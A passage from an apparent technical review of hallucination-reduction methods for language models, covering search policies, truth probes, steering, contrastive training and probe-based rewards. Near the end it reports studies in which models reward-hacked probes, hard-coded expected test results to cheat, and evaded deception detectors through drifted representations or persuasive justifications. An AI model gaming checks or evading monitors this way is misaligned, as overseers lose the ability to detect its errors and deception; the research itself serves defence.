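A builder can use the scoring rule from the section on measurement to decide when a search is worthwhile. Let p be the probability of a correct answer without a search and s the probability with one. If a wrong answer loses L points and a search costs k points in money and delay, searching raises the expected score when

(s − p)(1 + L) > k

Suppose a search deducts 0.1 points from the model's score and raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 95%. If errors carry no penalty, the search adds only 0.05 points before the deduction, so it isn't worthwhile. With an error penalty of L = 3, it adds 0.2 points, so the model should search even when it is already 90% sure. If searching makes the answer less reliable, as a single search did on StrategyQA, the model shouldn't search even with no deduction.

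In an invented example with 100 questions, a model answers the 65 it is confident about without searching and gets 57 right. It searches for the other 35 and gets 28 right. If it searched for all 100, it would also correct 6 of its 8 confident errors, but poor documents would lead it to get 2 of the 57 wrong.

| Policy | Searches | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search when unsure | 35 | 85 | 15 |
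| Always search | 100 | 89 | 11 |

The additional 65 searches prevent 4 errors, or about one error for every 16 searches. At 0.1 points each, the searches subtract 6.5 points from the score. Preventing the errors adds 4 points if errors carry no penalty and 16 if L is 3, so always searching is better only in the second case.

Searching only when the model is unsure may also save less computation than expected. FLARE usually did best when it searched for 40% to 80% of sentences. Each search required another run of the model, and a simple implementation also had to process the earlier text again. In Search-R1, the retrieved passages made the text longer, which adds computation to every later step.

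The main risk of searching only when the model is unsure is that p comes from the model's own confidence, which is too high for the errors that matter most. A builder can avoid relying on that confidence for subjects such as legal citations, drug doses and recent events by always requiring a search. For other subjects, the builder can rerun a random sample of questions that the model answered without searching, this time with a forced search, and count how many answers improve and how many get worse.

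## Detecting and correcting errors through internal representations

A wrong date to which a model assigns a 95% probability won't trigger a search. The model's internal representations may still reveal the error, because they contain information that doesn't reach the answer. Developers can use a probe to flag a likely error, or steering to try to prevent it. Both methods require access to these representations, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

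In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained small classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using LLaMA-7B's internal vectors. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the best classifier was right 83.3% of the time. They reported that such classifiers were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers.

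The gap overstates the model's knowledge because the classifier only had to judge answers that the researchers supplied, while the model had to generate a true one. The classifier could have been right about 56% of the time by labeling every answer false.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) makes a fairer comparison on TruthfulQA, since both methods chose from the same list of answers. LLaMA-2-Chat 7B chose correctly 31% of the time, while a method that read its internal representations scored 55% to 59%. For the 13B model, the scores were 36% and 50% to 54%. But a different prompt also raised the 13B model's score to 50% without using its internal representations, so some of the apparent hidden knowledge was available through better prompting.

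### Training a linear probe

The simplest probe is linear, which means that it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. Training one takes four steps:

1. Collect answers from the model and label each one true or false.
2. Run each question and answer through the model and record the vector at one layer, often at the answer's last token.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the vector.
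4. Test the classifier on new questions, including subjects that were absent from its training data.

The classifier is

p = σ(w · h + b)

- h is the recorded vector.
- w is a list of weights of the same length, and w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries.
- b is a constant.
- σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1, as in DPO.
- p is the estimated probability that the answer is false.

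Fitting changes only w and b. The loss is −log p for a false answer and −log(1 − p) for a true one.

Suppose the vectors had three entries instead of the thousands they have in practice, and that training produced w = (1.5, −2, 0.5) and b = −0.4. An answer with h = (0.8, −0.6, 0.2) gets a sum of 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 2.1, so p is 0.89. An answer with h = (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) gets a sum of −1.3, so p is 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would flag the first answer and accept the second. If the first answer was true, its loss would be 2.2, and further training would lower its score.

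### Flagging invented names and dates as the model writes

One label per answer is too coarse for a biography that mixes true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained probes to classify individual entities, such as names, dates and citations. They had models write long answers about people, scientific topics and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then labeled each entity as supported or not, and each token received the label of its entity.

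The probe scores each token using its vector from a layer near the end of the network. The model already computes these vectors, so the check adds almost no computation and can flag an entity while the model is still generating text.

In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Training therefore starts with a loss on every token and gradually shifts to a loss on the highest-scoring token of each entity. Under the second loss, at least one token of an invented entity should score high, while every token of a real entity should score low.

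The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROC, which here measures how well the scores separate invented entities from real ones. MATH has no such entities, so the team scored whole solutions. "Probe with LoRA" also fine-tunes the model, which improves detection but can change what the model writes.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
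| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Neither token entropy nor semantic entropy needs labelled answers. Token entropy is calculated from the model's next-token probabilities, and semantic entropy from several sampled answers grouped by meaning. A semantic entropy probe estimates semantic entropy from internal representations, so it needs no truth labels and, once trained, no repeated sampling. Obeso and colleagues note that such probes come close to semantic entropy from actual samples but don't match it.

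The benefit of labels was clearest for long answers. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on TriviaQA, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92.

Even the best probe makes many mistakes. With a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities on LongFact, it catches 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 80 supported entities and 20 invented ones, it would give about 22 warnings, including 8 false alarms, and miss about 6 invented entities.

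The labels are also unreliable. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In passages with planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A probe can learn these labeling mistakes, and a test that uses the same kind of labels counts them as correct.

The team also used a probe on SimpleQA to replace an answer with an abstention as soon as a token's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Abstaining raised that share, but cutting errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, a tradeoff the team considers impractical. Per hundred questions, the model would lose at most about 12 correct answers, but it starts with more than 56 wrong ones. On a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, the probe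 would be worth using if it removed more errors than correct answers.

### Truth, familiarity or style

A probe can separate true from false answers in its test set by measuring something else that differs between them, such as whether a name is familiar. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's text through a second model and used the second model's probe, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the second model's own text. The probe therefore can't depend mainly on uncertainty inside the model that wrote the text. It may partly measure whether the second model represents a name as familiar. Earlier research had found directions in internal representations that track whether a model can recall facts about an entity and that influence whether it answers.

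A probe of this kind could flag a real but obscure person and miss a false statement that contains no invented entity, such as "Marie Curie discovered penicillin." Obeso's team names such false relations as a central limitation of its method. But the probes also detected wrong solutions in MATH, so familiarity with names can't fully explain their performance.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that probes draw on two signals, one that flows from the question to the answer and one contained in the answer. To separate them, the researchers blocked attention to the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's predictions changed, using 12 models and four question sets. A probe that relies on the second signal might rate an answer as plausible even though it belongs to a different question.

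Another difficulty is that a probe may predict what the model will say instead of what is true. Suppose all the training examples come from ordinary conversations in which the model answers correctly, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The true answer and the model's output are then identical, so the probe can fit the data by learning either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that leaving the last tokens out of the recorded vectors doesn't solve this, because the labels still coincide.

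The remedy is to include training cases where the truth and the model's output differ, such as a role-play in which the model gives false answers on purpose. In that paper, a probe for truth fitted on mixed cases scored 1.000 at the final layer, and a probe for the output token scored 0.975. The same vectors contained both kinds of information, and the training data determined which one the probe detected.

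#### Transfer to other subjects and situations

*Rift* (2026) trained probes on honest answers and deliberate lies by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history, and the reverse also held. But each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the responses. Lies written to the same instruction may resemble one another whatever their subject, which could explain the perfect score.

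*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used more varied data and Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. They failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, or lies in settings that invert the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on the second kind of lie scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, far worse than chance, because it tended to rate false statements as more truthful than true ones.

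Training on all the types together gave good results on every type. A common direction for truth therefore exists in that model, but training a probe on one type doesn't necessarily recover it. The format matters too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight earlier linear probes, reports that a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly in chats.

These lie tests have limited relevance to hallucination. A lying model has the right answer stored and gives another, but a model that invents a birthday has no right answer stored, so a lie detector may miss the invention. Obeso's probes are closer to the problem because they were trained on invented facts. However, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below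 those trained on short ones.

### Adding a direction for truth

A successful probe shows that a direction in the vectors predicts truth, but not that moving the vectors along this direction will make answers true. Huang therefore recommends comparing any steering method with changes of the same size in random directions.

Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention was an early test of whether such a change helps. It works on attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block:

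1. Run labelled true and false answers through the model, and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Train a probe for each head and select the heads whose probes are most accurate. Many heads did no better than chance, so the team changed only 48.
3. For each selected head, find the direction from the average vector of the false answers to that of the true ones.
4. When the model writes, shift the output of these heads in that direction at every token.

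The shift is

new x = x + α σ θ

Here x is the head's output, θ is the unit-length direction, σ is the standard deviation of the recorded outputs along θ, and α is the strength. The team used α = 15, so the output of a head with σ = 0.2 moves by 3 units. Because the added vector is always the same, developers can build it into the model with almost no extra computation.

In TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The table shows each model before and after the intervention. The last column is the cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

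| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The size of the improvement depended on the direction of the shift. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, shifts in a random direction raised the combined score from 30.5% to only 31.2%, while shifts along the direction between the averages raised it to 42.3%. A direction that the team found without truth labels reached 33.4%, but they still needed labels to decide which end of it was "true". Putting example questions and answers in the prompt, a much simpler method, worked better than steering. It gave LLaMA-7B a combined score of 49.5%, and adding the intervention raised this only to 51.4%.

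### Comparing early and late layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, needed no direction for truth. They noticed that when LLaMA-7B predicts names and dates, its predictions often still change in the last layers, whereas it settles easy words earlier. DoLa uses this change to choose each token:

1. Apply the model's output step to the vectors of earlier layers as well as the last one, which gives a set of token probabilities for each layer.
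2. Pick the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones.
3. Discard tokens with less than 10% of the final probability of the most likely token.
4. Give each remaining token the score log(final probability / early probability), then turn the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose the model has to name the capital of Washington state. An early layer gives Seattle 40% and Olympia 5%, and the last layer gives Seattle 45% and Olympia 40%. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by the early layer's gives 1.125 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia, so Olympia ends up with about 88% if no other token passes the 10% rule. Seattle was already probable in the early layer because it is a plausible city, but Olympia's probability rose more between the two layers.

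Huang points out that a token can also gain probability because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake. The comparison does not show which case applies.

The table shows TruthfulQA results for four sizes of LLaMA. The multiple-choice score, MC2, is the true answers' share of the total probability the model assigns to all listed answers. The other columns cover answers the model writes itself.

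| Model | MC2 | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40.6 → 63.8 | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% |
| 13B | 43.3 → 64.9 | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% |
| 33B | 49.5 → 62.3 | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% |
| 65B | 46.9 → 64.6 | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 34.8% → 49.2% |

With the 33B model, DoLa raised the combined score by 17 points but also increased the share of false answers from 37.5% to 43.6%. The score rose because the model declined to answer only 8.2% of the questions, compared with 38.1% without DoLa, but some of the additional answers were false.

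### Editing vectors in a space for truth

A fixed direction may mix truth with other properties of the answers, such as their topic. *TruthX* (2024) tries to separate them with an auto-encoder, a small network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it. This auto-encoder compresses each vector into two spaces, a "semantic" space for meaning and a "truthful" space for truth. In the truthful space, training pulls together examples with the same truth value and pushes apart true and false answers with similar meanings. As the model generates text, TruthX shifts the model's vectors towards the true side of this space and converts them back.

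TruthX reportedly improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA by an average of 20% across 13 models. Reversing the edit produced fluent but false answers, which is good evidence that the direction influences what the model writes. In one example on the method's code page, ICTNLP's *TruthX*, a user asks Llama 2 7B which UFO report later proved to involve aliens. The original model describes five famous cases before stating that there is no proof. The edited model states from the start that there is no such evidence, and the reversed model describes a spaceship crash and an alien who spoke in clicks.

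The same page gives a strength of 4.5 for the multiple-choice test, more than four times the 1.0 it gives for free-form answers.

*TruthFlow* (2025) trained a model to compute a separate corrective shift for each question, because no single shift suits every input.

### Learning which neurons to adjust

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-CAS*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, use reinforcement learning to decide what to change for each input. Their system changes neurons, the units that each produce one number in an internal vector. The changes are temporary and leave the weights alone. The decision-making program, called an agent, trains on questions that the language model got wrong:

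1. **Describing the situation.** The agent receives an embedding of the input, scores for the model's original answer, the best scores so far and the number of attempts.
2. **Choosing a group.** A high-level network picks a group of neurons with a common function, such as a "language network".
3. **Choosing the change.** A low-level network decides whether to add noise to the neurons, set them to zero or scale them, and how strongly.
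4. **Selecting neurons.** A mask determines how much each neuron in the group takes part.
5. **Trying it.** The language model answers again with the change in place, and an evaluator scores the result.
6. **Learning.** PPO, the algorithm behind Search-R1's main results, makes successful choices more probable.

The mask multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The first, learned over many questions, measures how useful it generally is to change that neuron. The second measures how much the neuron contributed to the output for the current input. A neuron with values of 0.8 and 0.5 gets a mask value of 0.4, and one that contributed nothing to the output stays unchanged. Training penalises large masks so that the system changes few neurons.

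The reward for each attempt is

reward = w₁ × (fall in hallucination score) + w₂ × (change in relevance) + w₃ × (change in fluency) + exploration bonus

The three weights balance the aims, and the bonus encourages the agent to try new changes. A Llama 2 7B model scores free-form answers. For multiple-choice questions, the reward depends on whether the model picked the right option. Because the agent's input includes scores for the original answer, its choices depend on how well an evaluator can detect the hallucination.

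The table compares LLM-CAS with the unmodified Llama 2 7B Chat and two other steering methods. CAA adds a fixed vector, and SADI adapts its vector to the input. The first row is an average over four multiple-choice tests.

| Measure | Unmodified | CAA | SADI | LLM-CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average | 68.8% | 73.4% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| TriviaQA, exact answer | 41.6% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 44.3% |
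| TruthfulQA, truthful | 66.8% | 71.6% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 99.5% | 83.8% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| TruthfulQA, both | 66.5% | 60.0% | 69.7% | 70.8% |

On TruthfulQA, LLM-CAS made about 8 fewer false answers per hundred and about 5 more uninformative ones. Its lead over the best alternative is small in most rows of the results table, although Zhang and colleagues describe their method as consistently better. The simpler CAA came within 0.3 points of LLM-CAS on the multiple-choice average and beat it on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Inference-Time Intervention narrowly beat LLM-CAS on SST-2.

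The largest reported gain, 11 points, was on a task that involves choosing the right ending for a short story. SST-2 involves judging whether a film review is positive, and Winogrande involves working out what a pronoun refers to. Improvements on these tasks are weak evidence that a model invents fewer facts. The gain on TriviaQA, the most direct test of recall, was 2.7 points.

Some results also suggest that the method partly corrects how the model responds to a test's format. Mistral-7B's score on choosing between two story endings rose from 21.5% to 34.4%, but both scores are below the 50% or so that guessing would give.

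The team tested the parts of the system by replacing them with random choices. With a random mask, the multiple-choice average fell to 68.8%, the same as with no intervention. It fell to 65.7% with random actions and to 63.4% with both, so the learned choices clearly matter. The separate losses add up to 12.8 points, more than the combined loss of 10.3, although the paper says the combined loss exceeds their sum.

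Other steering methods from 2026 aim to limit side effects. Huang describes one that restricts changes in the directions most likely to disturb attention, and another that rotates vectors instead of adding to them. His review of 116 works includes 29 from 2026 on internal states, but he considers their tasks, models and definitions too different to combine the results. They therefore don't establish that any of these methods is more effective than LLM-CAS.

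### The cost of stronger steering

As Li and colleagues increased the intervention strength α, the combined score on TruthfulQA first rose and then fell. The model more often answered truthfully, but also more often replied "I have no comment". If α were high enough, all of its answers could be truthful but useless.

Dividing the combined score by the truthful share gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna. Vicuna's loss on web text rose by 0.73, so the typical probability it assigned to the actual next token fell by about half. For LLaMA-7B, this probability fell less, but still by more than a quarter.

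Where the change is made matters as much as its strength. When the team spread the intervention over individual vector entries instead of whole heads, LLaMA-7B gave truthful answers 55.3% of the time, the highest share in that comparison. But only about 71% of its answers were informative, and the loss on web text almost doubled to 4.01. In the *LLM-CAS* tests, CAA similarly raised truthfulness by about 5 points, but its combined score was below that of the unmodified model.

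### From multiple choice to free answers

Gains on multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to gains on free answers, and vice versa. A multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of prewritten answers, whereas in a free answer the model generates the text itself and steering affects every token. Inference-Time Intervention raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy by only 0.2 points but its share of truthful free answers by 17.5 points. DoLa raised the 33B model's multiple-choice (MC2) score by 13 points but made its free answers less truthful.

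Even two multiple-choice scores can show very different gains. With the 65B model, DoLa raised MC2 by almost 18 points but MC1 only from 30.8% to 31.1%. MC1 counts how often the model gives the highest probability to the right answer. DoLa moved probability towards true answers, but on most questions it didn't change which answer came first.

The early evidence for transfer to other subjects also came from multiple-choice tests. Li and colleagues applied the directions from TruthfulQA to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and had the model choose between the right answer and a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, where random guessing would score 50%, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

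TruthfulQA suits steering because it tests misconceptions, for which a model has often stored both the myth and the correction. Shifting the model's internal vectors can make the correction more likely. If a fact, such as a person's birthday, is missing from the training data, steering can at best make the model abstain.

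## Training with signals from internal representations

Steering changes a model's answers only while it is active. Using internal representations during training instead builds the change into the weights. Developers can add a loss that moves the vectors of true and false answers apart, reward answers that a probe scores highly, or steer the model during fine-tuning so that it doesn't learn to invent things.

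### Separating true answers from false ones

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar examples similar vectors and different examples different vectors. To reduce hallucinations, developers treat true answers as similar to one another and false answers as different from them. A common form of the loss is

loss = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))]

- s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of two true answers.
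- s⁻ is the similarity between the first true answer and a false one. The sum runs over all the false answers in the comparison.
- τ is a temperature. A lower value concentrates the loss on the false answers that are most similar to the true one.

Suppose one true answer has the vector (1, 0), another has (0.8, 0.6) and a false answer has (0.6, 0.8). The first answer's similarity is 0.8 to the other true answer and 0.6 to the false one, so with τ = 0.5 the loss is 0.51. If training moves the false answer's vector to (0, 1), its similarity to the first answer drops to zero and the loss falls to 0.18.

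Researchers first used such losses on older and smaller networks. *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022) applied one to short spans within replies. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) applied one to a BART network that turned database entries into sentences. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) chose its examples and losses according to whether the model's answer was correct, uncertain or wrong. It reports a higher share of truthful responses.

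Moving the vectors apart doesn't guarantee better answers. To choose a token, the model multiplies its last-layer vector by a matrix, which gives a score for every token. A difference between two vectors affects the choice only if this matrix turns it into a difference in scores. *TruthLens* (2026) found that in models that describe images, the last-layer vectors of real and invented objects were clearly separable without any contrastive training, but the difference had little effect on the scores.

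#### A small test with GPT-2

Nyantakyi (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis, used a simpler loss that only pushes vectors apart:

loss = max(0, cosine similarity − 0.3)

For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), this loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the similarity falls to 0.3, so training does not reduce it further.

The thesis fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in four steps:

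1. GPT-2 wrote up to eight answers to each question, and a program altered one of them, for example by changing a number or swapping Paris for London.
2. A small classifier estimated how likely each answer was to be factual. Answers at 0.7 or above counted as true, those at 0.3 or below as false, and the program discarded the rest.
3. Training raised the probability of the true answers and lowered that of tokens in the false ones.
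4. The contrastive loss separated the vectors of the two groups.

Reported accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.4%. This is the share of cases in which the classifier that had chosen GPT-2's training examples gave the same verdict on GPT-2's answer and the reference answer. An answer could therefore count as accurate because the classifier rejected both. The published scores imply that the classifier accepted about 64% of GPT-2's answers before training and about three quarters afterwards, but fewer than half of the reference answers. The experiment shows that GPT-2 learned to produce answers that the classifier accepted more often, but not that the answers became truer or how much the contrastive loss contributed.

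### Correcting probabilities with two small networks

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HADEMIF*, adjust the model's token probabilities with two small networks, which together add less than 2% to its parameters. One is a decision tree that takes in statistics about the prediction, such as its entropy, the gap between the two most probable tokens and the agreement between three sampled responses. Its output, d, is meant to be the probability that the prediction is a hallucination. The other network takes in the hidden states and gives every token v a value m(v). The new probability is proportional to

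p(v) / m(v)^d

Suppose the model gives a wrong date a probability of 60% and the right date 40%, and the second network gives the wrong date a value of 0.8 and the right date 0.2. The right date's probability rises to 70% if d is 0.9, but only to 43% if d is 0.1, which leaves the wrong date more likely.

Training needs no labels for hallucinations. The networks learn to make the correct answers in the training data more probable after the adjustment. The team can leave the language model unchanged or fine-tune it in alternation with the networks, which takes three steps:

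1. Train the two networks for 40 epochs.
2. Update the language model with LoRA on a batch of examples, using the adjusted probabilities in the loss.
3. Update the two networks on the same loss, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

Because the language model learns to work with the adjustment, this isn't purely a change to its weights.

The table gives averages for Llama 2 7B on five short-answer question sets. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, except for methods that produce their own confidence score. Calibration-Tuning, one of the baselines, teaches a model to judge whether its answers are correct.

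| Method | Accuracy, most confident half of answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 0.118 |
| R-Tuning | 42.8% | 0.163 |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3% | 0.125 |
| Calibration-Tuning | 47.6% | 0.075 |
| HADEMIF, model unchanged | 52.0% | 0.070 |
| HADEMIF with fine-tuning | 54.1% | 0.058 |

Fine-tuning with HADEMIF halved the calibration error, but the gains in accuracy were uneven. Accuracy on the half of the answers the model was most confident in rose from 38.8% to 65.3% on WikiQA but stayed at 50% on TriviaQA. On long texts, the average rose by only about one point. This accuracy measure can also improve because the model ranks its answers better, even if it gives just as many wrong ones. The evidence therefore supports HADEMIF more as a way to decide which answers to trust than as a way to prevent errors.

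Simple agreement between samples remained a strong alternative to HADEMIF. On WikiQA, a user who wanted at least 50% accuracy could keep 62% of the answers with agreement and 34% with HADEMIF.

### Using a probe as the reward

Fact-checking with web search is expensive during reinforcement learning, which may need millions of judgements. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues ran the fact-checking once, trained probes to predict its results, and used the probes' predictions as the reward. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

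They had Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, write long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, then checked about five million claims in these answers. The probes are somewhat more complex than linear ones, because they combine vectors from many tokens. Training the model has five steps:

1. The model writes a long answer.
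2. One probe finds the claims, and another estimates the probability that each is unsupported. Claims at 0.7 or above are candidates for the next step.
3. In a separate prompt, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a sentence that does so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
4. A third probe scores the corrections and a fourth scores the retractions.
5. Reinforcement learning similar to GRPO updates the model using these scores.

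An unreadable attempt receives a reward of −0.2, and one that is too vague or keeps the claim receives 0. A specific correction receives the probe's estimate of the probability that it fixed the error, between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction receives 0.65 times the estimate from its own probe, apart from a small term that balances the two actions. A near-perfect retraction receives about 0.62, so a correction receives a higher reward only if its probe estimate is higher than that.

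The team tested the model on 999 new questions. During answering, the system can insert each correction or retraction into the text before the model continues. It can also sample 32 versions and use the probes to pick one. The figures below are per-answer averages over three training runs, calculated from the published results. The third column excludes errors the model corrected or retracted and includes true claims it wrongly changed.

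| Set-up | Unsupported claims written | Remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Original model, probes and inserted corrections | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, probes and inserted corrections | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, best of 32 versions | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

The reported 58% reduction depends on running the probes at answer time. Without them, the trained model wrote 10% fewer unsupported claims, and this is the only part of the gain that comes entirely from the model's weights. The model still made about 63 claims per answer, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

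Inserting the corrections helped most because the model no longer built on its earlier mistakes. With corrections inserted, even the untrained model wrote about a quarter fewer unsupported claims. When the trained and untrained models both used the probes, training increased the reduction by 26 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions was less effective. It achieved a 39% reduction with the probes but did not change the model's own error rate without them.

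#### What the reward overlooks

The probes flagged 56% of the unsupported claims in the final system. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and failed to resolve the rest. The probes also flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model had kept between 29% and 44% of these true claims, but the trained model retracted or changed almost all of them because the reward never gave points for keeping a claim.

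A wrong retraction can also spoil the rest of an answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court case, the model corrected an error, then wrongly wrote that it knew of no such case. It continued to discuss the case and kept retracting what it wrote. Prasad and colleagues found such derailments in about 3% of answers.

Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. These figures exclude the cost of training the probes, which required Gemini's labels for the five million claims and about 660,000 corrections and retractions.

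Having Gemma grade its own corrections in writing would have been simpler than using the probes, but it worked poorly. The team sampled 256 attempts from the untrained model for each flagged error. Choosing among them with the probes resolved about 34% of the errors, compared with about 22% when choosing with Gemma's written grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on the written grades made the model hallucinate more.

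### Steering a model while it learns

Some methods aim to stop fine-tuning from making a model worse. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described persona vectors, directions in a model's internal representations that correspond to character traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists three: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Fine-tuning can shift a model along such a direction even when the training data is about something else. In one experiment, training on insecure code shifted a model towards "evil", apparently because that was an easier way to fit the data than learning only to write insecure code.

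To prevent such a shift, developers can add the unwanted vector themselves during training:

1. Prompt the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and record its internal vectors both times.
2. Subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first. This gives a direction v for each layer.
3. Keep the direction from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.
4. During fine-tuning, replace the vector h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
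5. Remove the added vector when training ends.

Pushing a model towards hallucination during fine-tuning can prevent it from learning to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model no longer has to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the training answers are easiest to fit when the vectors lie 3 units further along v. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn to produce those 3 units. If the program adds them instead, the weights have nothing to learn in that direction, and the shift disappears when the added vector is removed. If the program adds only 2 units, the weights learn the remaining one.

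Adding a persona vector during fine-tuning could help when the training data teaches a model to invent details, such as examples with facts it doesn't know. But this assumes that the harm lies along a single direction. Kaplan and colleagues found that learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones with similar representations, which a fixed vector wouldn't prevent. Steering experiments support the claim that persona vectors influence behaviour, but a model with a weaker tendency to make things up doesn't necessarily have a lower error rate. Showing that it does would require comparing wrong answers and abstentions on factual questions after fine-tuning with and without the vector.

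### When the model learns to satisfy the probe

The main objection to training on a probe is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a probe may have learned that true answers tend to be written in a certain style. Reinforcement learning can then increase the reward by teaching the model to write in that style instead of teaching it to answer truthfully.

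Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) produced this failure in a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on an arithmetic game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A linear probe initially separated correct from wrong solutions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Using it to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Using it as the reward lowered accuracy by 22 to 25 points, because the model exploited features of style and layout that had been more common in correct solutions.

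They also tried multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check of the arithmetic, so a wrong solution received almost no reward, however high its probe score. Training stayed stable, but the gain of 2.8 points could be due to chance. They tested probe rewards on only one very small model and used no factual questions, so the results show that the failure can happen but not how likely it is in larger systems.

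#### Why a frozen copy helps only partly

Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy's vectors depend only on the text it processes, so the model in training can raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own vectors. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the post that accompanied the paper, cites this as one reason the method changed the model's behaviour instead of hiding its errors from the probes.

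However, a model can also evade a probe through the text it writes. *The Obfuscation Atlas* trained models against deception detectors on programming tasks where they could cheat by writing the expected test results into the code. Some models kept cheating, but their internal vectors no longer triggered the detector. Others evaded it through their text, typically by including a justification for the cheating. The vectors changed because of drift during reinforcement learning, which occurred even without a penalty from the detector. Using a frozen copy of the model protects a probe from this drift, but a model can still evade the probe by writing persuasive text.

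*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* used a lie detector to help label 65,000 examples containing truthful and deceptive responses. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the study, deception fell when the detector caught a high share of lies, the model learned from answers collected in advance, and a strong KL penalty kept it close to its starting point. A high detection rate is hard to guarantee for new kinds of text. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors trained on lies from open models barely beat simple prompting in unfamiliar cases.

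### Checking with a fresh probe and outside facts

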